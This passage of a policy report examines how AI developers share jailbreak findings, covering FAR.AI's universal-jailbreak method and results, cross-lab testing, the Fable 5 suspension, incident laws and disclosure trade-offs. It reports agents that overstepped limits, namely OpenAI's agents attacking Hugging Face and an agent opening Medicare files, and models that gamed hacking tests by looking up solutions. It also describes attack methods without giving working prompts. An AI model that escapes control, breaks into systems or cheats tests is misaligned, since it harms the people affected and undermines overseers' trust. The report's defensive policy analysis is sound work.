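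There are several ways to reduce the uncertainty:

- The Justice Department reviews planned business conduct on request and states whether it expects to challenge it. The Forum could submit its agreement and publish the reply.
- The department and the FTC are updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).
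- Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. In September Claims Journal reported that it had become part of an annual defence bill, but that no AI proposal was likely to pass before the end of the year.

In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether developers that coordinate on safety need special protection or existing law is enough.

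Holland & Knight also list intellectual property and trade secrets among the risks of cooperation. A company can lose legal protection for a trade secret if it shares the secret with a competitor without a promise of confidentiality. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential and protect intellectual property, which should make members more willing to share a working filter as well as the attack it blocks.

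### Sharing against distillation

Rivals have a stronger reason to share findings when the same problem costs them all money. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, an April 2026 Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times, describes the three companies using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes adversarial when a competitor violates a provider's terms by sending its model huge numbers of requests and training a rival product on the answers. The companies hope to recognise these campaigns sooner and work out who is behind them by comparing what they see.

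US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year, according to an unnamed source cited in the report. A cheap copy of Claude could take customers from OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic. Rivals have less commercial reason to help each other stop jailbreaks, because a company with strong safeguards may win customers from one with weak safeguards.

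The companies also acted on distillation in February 2026. OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee about it on 12 February. On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists a brief on adversarial distillation dated the same day.

The companies also have a safety motive for sharing. Meserole points out that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases an open-weight model, people can misuse it without a jailbreak. Despite both commercial and safety motives, the companies exchanged only limited information because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. It is also possible that they share as much about jailbreaks as about distillation, but that less of it has reached the press.

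### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models and published the results, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

- Anthropic found that o3, a reasoning model, was better aligned than its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, and cooperated with little resistance when testers asked for help planning terrorist attacks, designing biological weapons and making drugs.
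- OpenAI found that Claude was more vulnerable than its own models to certain jailbreaks. Claude followed complex instructions well. In tests for made-up facts, it refused to answer up to 70% of the time to avoid making a false statement.

Both companies warned that these tests were artificial and might not reflect ordinary use. Anthropic added that its setup may have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, especially on tasks involving external tools.

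A rival may test for problems that the developer has not thought to look for. Anthropic's favorable finding about o3 is more credible than a similar claim from OpenAI would have been, since Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise a competitor. But a company may soften its criticism of a rival's models if it expects the rival to publish a report on its own models.

The companies negotiated a second round but do not appear to have carried it out. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had been close to a deal. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes a legally binding agreement under which each company would look for vulnerabilities in the other's commercially available models and keep none of the other's data. The South Korean broadcaster SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽,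 '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* adds that one source did not know whether the companies had finalised the deal before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Both companies declined to comment.

Under the proposed terms, each company would have tested only models that were already available to the public, so an attacker might have found a flaw first. The rule against keeping data was presumably meant to prevent distillation, since a company could train its own model on a record of a rival's answers.

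Elon Musk proposed in September that rival developers review each other's models before release. That would catch flaws earlier, but each developer would have to show a competitor an unreleased product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has instead supported Amodei's plan to put independent evaluators inside each company. These evaluators could test an unreleased model without a competitor seeing it, but they would not necessarily know which attacks other developers have seen.

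### Joint projects and papers

Meserole describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber as ways to let trusted defenders use a model's hacking skills to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Glasswing's results are mostly about flaws in other people's programs, so it is at best an indirect way to learn about jailbreaks. Partners who use a strong model every day may notice where its safeguards fail, but this helps other developers only if someone tells them.

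Anthropic has also worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which could make shared findings easier to discuss. Amazon's June 2026 finding about Claude Fable 5 is a rare public case of one Forum member's discovery leading another to change its safeguards, but it also led the US government to restrict the model. The Forum's May brief warns that companies share less if they fear regulatory penalties, and this case gives them some reason for that fear.

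Staff at rival companies also learn from each other by writing papers together, as researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did with *The Attacker Moves Second*. The Forum has published shared guidance on reducing biological misuse, testing models in several languages and securing AI agents.

Members still have to apply such guidance. The Forum published its brief on agent security on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Five weeks was probably too little time to rebuild a testing system, but in late May OpenAI had already seen agents access the internet against the rules.

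### FAR.AI's test of four models

If developers shared and used what they know, publicly known jailbreak techniques should fail on all their models. FAR.AI tested this in July 2026. Its leaderboard gave the headline costs, and Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, explain the method:

1. The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online communities. They adapted most of them, because developers tend to block exact copies of well-known prompts.
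2. They combined the techniques into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.
3. They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Outside experts reviewed the more technical half.
4. They tried every attack on a few requests in each domain. Attacks that worked at least half the time went on to a larger set, and the survivors of that round faced all 72 requests.
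5. They called an attack universal if it got detailed, relevant help with at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search (of 1,000) | From the expert's set (of 500) | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
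| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The expert's attacks are the most worrying. About 77% of them were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, and 46% were universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the expert had not tailored them to either model, so an experienced attacker would hardly need to search for one. The cost estimates are for a random search by someone with FAR.AI's tools, which makes them better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

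The other two models may still have universal jailbreaks, even though the random search found none. If 0.3% of random attacks worked on a model, and each attack were independent, 1,000 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time (0.997^1000). The search can therefore rule out success rates much above 0.3% but not lower ones, so FAR.AI gives only a minimum cost for these models. The search also left out adaptive attacks such as AISI's, which got past filters at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

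The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. FAR.AI used automated graders to decide which answers were harmful, and people checked 600 of these decisions. The graders missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2% of the failures as successes. On the other hand, Timm and colleagues did not check whether the dangerous answers were accurate, so some may have been useless to an attacker. Such errors are unlikely to explain a difference between hundreds of jailbreaks and none.

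### Why Forum membership did not ensure strong safeguards

Google had been part of the sharing agreement for over a year when FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacks relied mostly on public techniques, and other developers had already published suitable defences. Google DeepMind had also published work on probes for Gemini. So a lack of information was probably not Google's main problem.

Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards result from more than a year of building and testing several layers of defence. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defences with ChatGPT agent that July. FAR.AI also tested one earlier model from each company, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreaks. Both companies had evidently continued this work across several models.

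Google may also have been less willing to block legitimate requests. When Kramár and colleagues set thresholds for their probes, they weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. This doesn't show how Google set every filter on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a company that makes this trade-off throughout its products will let more attacks through.

Part of the gap may lie outside the Forum's scope, because some of the 249 Gemini jailbreaks may not concern the threats that members agreed to share information about. The Forum names chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, while FAR.AI also tested requests about explosives and included in its total any attack that worked only on those.

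FAR.AI sent the developers a full version of its findings before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Neither Google nor xAI appears to have replied publicly, so outsiders can't tell whether Google tried the available defences and found them unsuitable, had not finished installing them, or had other priorities.

Four models are too few to measure the effect of Forum membership. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with strong results, are members, but so is Google, and xAI is not. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models, but those tests are unlikely to be the main cause of their success, since both companies had deployed layered defences before they published the test results in August 2025.

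An earlier FAR.AI test gives more direct evidence of what happens after developers hear about a problem. In 2025 FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models would often try to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation, even without a jailbreak. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that newer versions from all three companies did this far less often, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested later models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. They found that GPT and Claude almost never complied on extreme topics, but Gemini had become worse.

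The three companies might have made the first improvements anyway. But the retest shows that a developer can lose an improvement when it releases its next model, so a Forum member that receives a jailbreak should block it on the current model and also test for it before every release.

### Gray Swan's results in December 2026

Gray Swan's tracker provides newer results. It measures how often one attempt at a jailbreak gets help with chemical or biological weapons. The Gray Swan results for three models from November 2026 are:

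| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Google's model failed roughly two to four times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. FAR.AI found a much larger gap, but it counted techniques that worked on most requests in a domain, while Gray Swan counts single successful attempts. The new figures therefore can't show how much Google has improved since July.

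Small differences matter more when an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, ten attempts would break Gemini 4 Neon's chemical safeguards at least once about 44% of the time, and would break GPT-6.2 Astra's about 13% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but iAfrica reports that Gray Swan found chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

Despite Google's weaker results elsewhere in the tracker, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best results on prompt injection, slightly ahead of Anthropic's models. Google DeepMind also helped develop CaMeL. This is consistent with Google having put more work into some defences than others, though test results cannot show how a company divided its budget.

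### Developers outside the Forum

Meserole still listed six Forum members in June 2026, and they did not include xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Cohere or the Chinese developers. These companies can read published research, and they sometimes hear about a flaw directly from whoever finds it. For example, Microsoft told Mistral and Cohere about Skeleton Key, and FAR.AI gives other developers its full report on request. But only members can use the Forum's private collections of jailbreaks.

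In February 2026 the Forum said it planned to try sharing with outside companies, starting with other frontier developers. In May it still described this as future work, and it does not appear to have announced a trial since.

Members have a reason to help even the competitors with the weakest safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so a strong filter on Claude gives the public limited protection if Grok provides the same help. xAI can evidently improve, since the red-teamer's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, although the newer model did no better in the other four domains.

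Sharing more widely also has risks. Every new recipient increases the chance that a working jailbreak will leak, and some companies may not use what they receive. Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply when he reported a jailbreak to xAI. The Forum could begin by sending outside developers a description of the type of flaw and a recommended defence. It could then share the full recipe with those that name a responsible person and sign a confidentiality agreement. For an open-weight model, the recipe would help only with the next release.

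Chinese developers would be harder to include. Forum members accuse some of them of copying American models. Meserole has also requested guidance on export controls, which suggests that sharing with foreign companies could raise additional legal questions. For now, these developers probably depend mostly on public research.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate organisation to set safety standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the organisation is modelled on FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

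Such an organisation could require members to act on what they learn, which the Forum's agreement does not appear to do. It might, for example, make every member pass a test like FAR.AI's before releasing a model. Its founders would also be setting rules for smaller competitors, which is close to what Ferguson worries about. An independent testing body and published criteria would reduce that concern, but xAI would still have to agree to join.

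## Telling governments

A government that hears about a jailbreak can force the model off the market, which a rival developer can't do. The US government did this to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and lifted its restrictions after Anthropic agreed to tell officials more in future.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic told the US government about the planned release of Fable 5 several times and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). US and British government testers, private firms and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

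The main events, in US Eastern time, were:

- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders.
- 11 June, evening: Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.
- 12 June, 1 pm: The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source.
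- 12 June, 5:21 pm: Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals from both models. The company shut off access for everyone, and Fable 5 was gone by about 10 pm.
- 26 June: The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- 30 June: The Commerce Department withdrew the controls, 18 days after imposing them.
- 1 July: Fable 5 became available worldwide, with a new classifier.

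The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government had never before extended export controls to AI models and access to them in this way. Giving a foreign national access counts as an export even inside the United States, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

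The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) also cites a source familiar with Anthropic, who said nobody had told the company of a national security threat before the 90-minute demand. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*. Anthropic may therefore have known about the technique for some time without knowing how seriously the government took it.

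It is also unclear how much the government checked. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. S&P Global (2026) reports that other departments did not formally review the order, because the rules for this kind of letter do not require it. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the letter, which left little time to test a finding about a new model.

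### Whether the finding gave attackers anything new

Anthropic bases its case on a comparison with weaker models. It reports that several could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and that all eight it tried could reproduce the report's one example of an exploit.

Anthropic also asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. She concluded that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive help and that the model had worked as intended. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that she thought any attempt to block the technique would only make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's new classifier partly supports her view, since it blocks the technique but also flags routine coding more often. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's strongest models are good at finding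 and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

The administration seems to have been more concerned about the underlying model. One official told Axios that no other model was a national security threat, because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. If a technique gets past the safeguards on such a model, an official may reasonably worry about what the model will produce next, even if the first results are harmless.

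Anthropic's comparison does not fully answer that worry. Amazon had used code with known vulnerabilities, so it is not surprising that weaker models also found them. A better test would apply the same technique to software with flaws that only Fable 5 could find. If the model found them, the technique would give attackers an ability they couldn't get from weaker models. If the classifiers blocked the request or the model missed the flaws, Anthropic would be right to call the jailbreak minor. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to its strongest models, but its post does not describe a test like this.

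Few people could have run one.

| Who | Had Amazon's report? | Could test the original Fable 5? | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes, before the shutdown | Invests in Anthropic and competes with it |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Wanted its product back on sale |
| CAISI | Probably | Yes, it tested the old and new safeguards | Belongs to the department that issued the order |
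| Moussouris | Yes | No sign that she did | Anthropic chose her |
| Other signatories of the letter | Apparently not | Only from 9 to 12 June | Relied on general experience of such models |

According to *Feds freaked over Fable 5* (2026), Moussouris says she was the only outside expert to read the report. She also says Anthropic is not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). She described the technique publicly on 15 June, when the model was already offline. Anthropic changed the classifier before the model returned, so outsiders could never try the known technique on the original system.

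That leaves CAISI best placed to judge. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree that both the old and the new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". That judgement covers the safeguards as a whole and doesn't establish whether Amazon's technique helped attackers. On the public evidence, Anthropic was right about the results in the report. The government may have had a good reason to worry about the technique, but it has not published one.

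### What Anthropic agreed to tell the government

Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

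Anthropic's own promises are more specific. When it finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it promises to notify the appropriate officials and give them the new safeguard to test. It also promises to show government partners its reports on attackers before publishing them. It did not define "significant" or set a deadline, so an official who heard about a jailbreak six weeks after Anthropic found it could not easily show that the company had broken its word. Anthropic later drafted a severity scale, which could resolve both problems if the company and the government agreed, for example, that any jailbreak rated high or critical required notice within two days.

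Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can also voluntarily give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that path. In June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Developers can legally decline to take part in the scheme, but after June they have good reason to expect trouble from the government if they do.

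### Voluntary testing by government institutes

AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States can test a model more thoroughly than an outside researcher because developers give them more access. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given AISI access to safeguard prototypes that were not yet public and versions of models without the usual refusals, to test OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. AISI's testers could also read the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations, which helped them find out why an attack had failed and what might work instead.

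The testers report flaws privately and the developer tries to fix them. OpenAI said AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to changes in its software, policy enforcement and classifier training.

In July 2025, CAISI's testers found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser for its user. They combined these with a prompt injection into an attack that succeeded about half the time and could have let an outsider take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of receiving the report. The fix was quick because these were partly ordinary software bugs. Both organisations described the case publicly that September.

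The institutes publish much less than they tell developers. AISI, for example, left key details out of its paper on the automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters. CAISI has published findings about the tests themselves. NIST, its parent agency, described how CAISI checked whether models had cheated on 40 hacking exercises by looking up solutions online. CAISI found three instances by GPT-5 and one by o3. Other testers can use these findings to design better exercises, without helping anyone get past a safeguard.

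CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and has no permanent director. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress unwelcome findings, while others hope the arrangement will bring the centre more influence and money.

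The rules for testing are also secret. The White House finalised its voluntary framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A customer who reads that the government has tested a model therefore can't find out what the testers looked for or whether the developer fixed what they found. CAISSI could publish the date of each test, the areas it covered and whether any serious flaw remained at release. Publishing these details would not reveal how to attack the model.

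### What the law requires

Three sets of rules require developers to report some incidents, whether or not they have a good relationship with officials. All three mainly cover harm that has already happened.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
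- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

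The developer has 15 days from discovery to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, including its definition of an incident, but developers will have only 72 hours to report one.

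Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code sets deadlines for a first report according to the harm. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Fuller reports follow.

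| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Does a jailbreak alone count? | No | No | No, but the developer may have to revise its risk report |
| Who receives the report? | Office of Emergency Services | New York State | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
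| What may the developer remove from documents it publishes? | Trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

California's redaction rules apply to the safety frameworks and model reports that developers must publish. A developer that removes something must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public won't see even a redacted copy. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of these reports, with the information anonymised and combined.

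None of these rules would have required Anthropic to report Amazon's finding about Fable 5, because nobody had used the finding to cause harm. The US government's strongest known response to a jailbreak followed that finding.

The reporting rules are harder to apply to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The attack injured nobody, so whether SB 53 covered it would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. The EU code fits better because it lists cyberattacks among the breaches that developers must report within five days, though the model that did most of the damage was never on the market.

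A jailbreak can still matter indirectly under California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A developer whose framework promises to fix universal jailbreaks before release could break the law by ignoring one. Such promises may be hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI defended its use of indirect tests and internal expert judgement, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the company was treating clear criteria as ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026).

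### Sharing, reporting and response

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum says that people often confuse three activities:

| | When it happens | Who tells whom | Example from this report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continually, before anything goes wrong | Developers, researchers and governments tell each other, usually by choice | AISI tells OpenAI about a flaw in a filter |
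| Incident reporting | After an event that meets a set definition | A developer tells an authority, usually because it must | A developer tells California that a model has caused a death |
| Incident response | As soon as someone identifies an incident | The developer's own teams work with whoever can help | OpenAI takes a compromised service offline |

The Forum wants authorities to define reportable incidents narrowly. If every near-miss required a formal report, officials would receive so many that they might overlook the serious ones. The Forum also wants deadlines that leave time for analysis, and the EU code meets this concern fairly well by asking for a short first report and the details later. The Forum also warns that an office that receives reports may not have the staff to act on them.

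The Forum worries most that developers will share less if sharing can trigger a reporting duty or a penalty. Suppose a developer notices that its agents have found a way onto the internet during a test, and stops them before they do any damage. Other developers would benefit from a warning that week. If the warning could start an investigation, the developer's lawyers might hold it back until they worked out what the company was liable for.

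US agencies took a step towards such a channel on 16 October 2026, when they issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. They recommend that developers share details of "control incidents" and near-misses with CAISSI and the National Security Agency, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. In a control incident, an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that agents that follow a prompt injection don't count, because an attacker has instructed them. By the same logic, a user's jailbreak wouldn't count either.

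The opposite worry is that developers will tell officials in confidence what they should also tell the public. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the incidents that OpenAI allegedly did not disclose may have been trivial, but outsiders cannot check.

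OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, which included publishing technical and independent reports, and that every major lab has identified the same challenge. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also quotes the complaint's claim that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the full extent of the risk. A court has yet to test these claims, but they suggest that voluntary disclosure can leave out a great deal, since the larger number came out only after the state began investigating. People outside the company can also need this information to protect themselves. Australia's government learned that an OpenAI agent had opened files in its Medicare portal, but not until 84 days after it happened.

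Both worries are reasonable, and the law can address them by protecting a report without excusing the event it describes. American aviation takes roughly this approach. Pilots can send confidential safety reports to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally can't use them to punish the pilot, though the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A government could similarly promise not to fine an AI developer on the basis of a warning the developer shared voluntarily. It could still act on evidence from elsewhere, and the developer would still have to file any report the law requires.

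Developers that receive this kind of protection should have to publish some basic facts. Every three months, each developer could publish how many incidents and serious jailbreaks it had reported in confidence, when it discovered each one and whether it had fixed it. It could wait to describe a particular flaw until a fix was in place. California's yearly summary will combine the figures for all developers, so readers won't be able to tell a company with 50 incidents from one with none. Under the October practices, developers should give the public details as early as feasible, where appropriate, but a developer that ignores the practices faces no penalty.

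## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

Once a developer has warned the companies and officials who need to know about a jailbreak, it has to decide what to tell everyone else. Attacks and defences need separate decisions because anyone who reads about a new attack can try it, while a published defence mostly helps other developers, though it may also help attackers get round it.

### The case for and against publishing an attack

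Publishing an attack warns people the finder would never have thought to contact, such as engineers at a small company that has built a chatbot on an open-weight model. They can read the paper and test for the flaw. Customers also learn what risk they are taking. A hospital that reads about a prompt injection against email assistants may decide not to connect one to patient records. Publication also pressures a developer that has ignored private reports.

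Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe how organisations used to publish supposedly anonymous data about their users. Experts had doubts about this for years, but organisations took the privacy risk seriously only after researchers demonstrated it by identifying people in data from AOL, Netflix and other sources. Hall and colleagues also point out that hiding a flaw doesn't remove it, and someone malicious may still find it.

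The case for withholding an attack is much the same as for confidentiality in bug bounties. Criminals can use a published attack before a repair is ready, copies of open-weight models never get the repair, and nobody can undo publication.

What a developer publishes affects how much an attacker gains. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a proposal for testing models against jailbreaks, recommends asking whether a release only documents a weakness or makes it materially easier to exploit. A table of success rates would usually only document the weakness, but working prompts would make it easier to exploit.

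Publishing an attack also helps less if few people work on fixing it, because a developer hoping for a fix from others may wait a long time. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, finds that researchers in several areas of AI security, including language models, produce more work on attacks than on defences.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, but held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Some critics also drew on software security, but argued that OpenAI should release the larger versions. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile.

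Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought people in this debate relied too heavily on ideas from software security. They asked what determines whether publishing knowledge helps attackers more than defenders. The table lists four of their main questions. The software column follows their account, and the other two columns apply the questions to jailbreaks, which they did not discuss.

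| Question | Software bug | Jailbreak of a model the developer runs | Jailbreak of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often, since bugs are plentiful | Likely if it is simple, less so if it takes experts weeks | The same |
| Can attackers use what is published? | Easily, if it includes working code | Easily, if it includes working prompts | The same, and no developer can close their accounts |
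| Does a good fix exist? | Usually a complete one | Usually a partial one | Not one that an attacker has to install |
| Can the fix reach everyone? | Often, through automatic updates | Yes, the developer changes its own system | No |

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that in AI, publication will harm security more than it helps in a significant share of cases, and that this will happen more often than in software. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had recently imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice.

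That reason does not apply to most jailbreaks of models such as Claude or ChatGPT, because the developer can change the filters for every user at once. These jailbreaks fall between software bugs and the cases that worried Shevlane and Dafoe, since the developer can fix them quickly but rarely completely.

Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis also helps with deciding how much detail to publish. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves, which they call the "Goldilocks zone". A general description of a jailbreak mostly helps experts who had missed the idea. Code that automates the jailbreak also helps people who could not have turned the description into an attack, so a developer should have a stronger reason to release code than a description.

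Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, often made by researchers, that publishing is justified because someone else would soon have published the same thing. They object that every researcher could use it, and suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They do accept a similar argument about attackers, since publishing a technique gives criminals little help if they would find it anyway. Anthropic said it expected others to discover many-shot jailbreaking soon. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, this supported publication only to the extent that those others included attackers.

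*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applies their framework to the release of whole models and tentatively concludes that openness favours attackers more in AI than in software. This conclusion is based on argument, not measurement, and no study appears to have tested the framework by comparing the harm from published and unpublished jailbreaks.

### An exposure calculation

A simple calculation shows which facts matter most. Suppose a jailbreak works on two developers' models and neither has fixed it. If nobody publishes it, both models stay vulnerable for 300 days. If someone does, the developers hurry and fix it in 30 days, but *m* times as many attackers try it during that time. Count one unit of exposure for each day that one model is open to the original number of attackers:

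- unpublished: 2 models × 300 days = 600 units;
- published: 2 models × 30 days × *m* = 60*m* units.

Publishing does less harm if 60*m* is below 600, that is, if *m* is below 10. In general, publishing does less harm when *m* is smaller than the factor by which it speeds up the repair.

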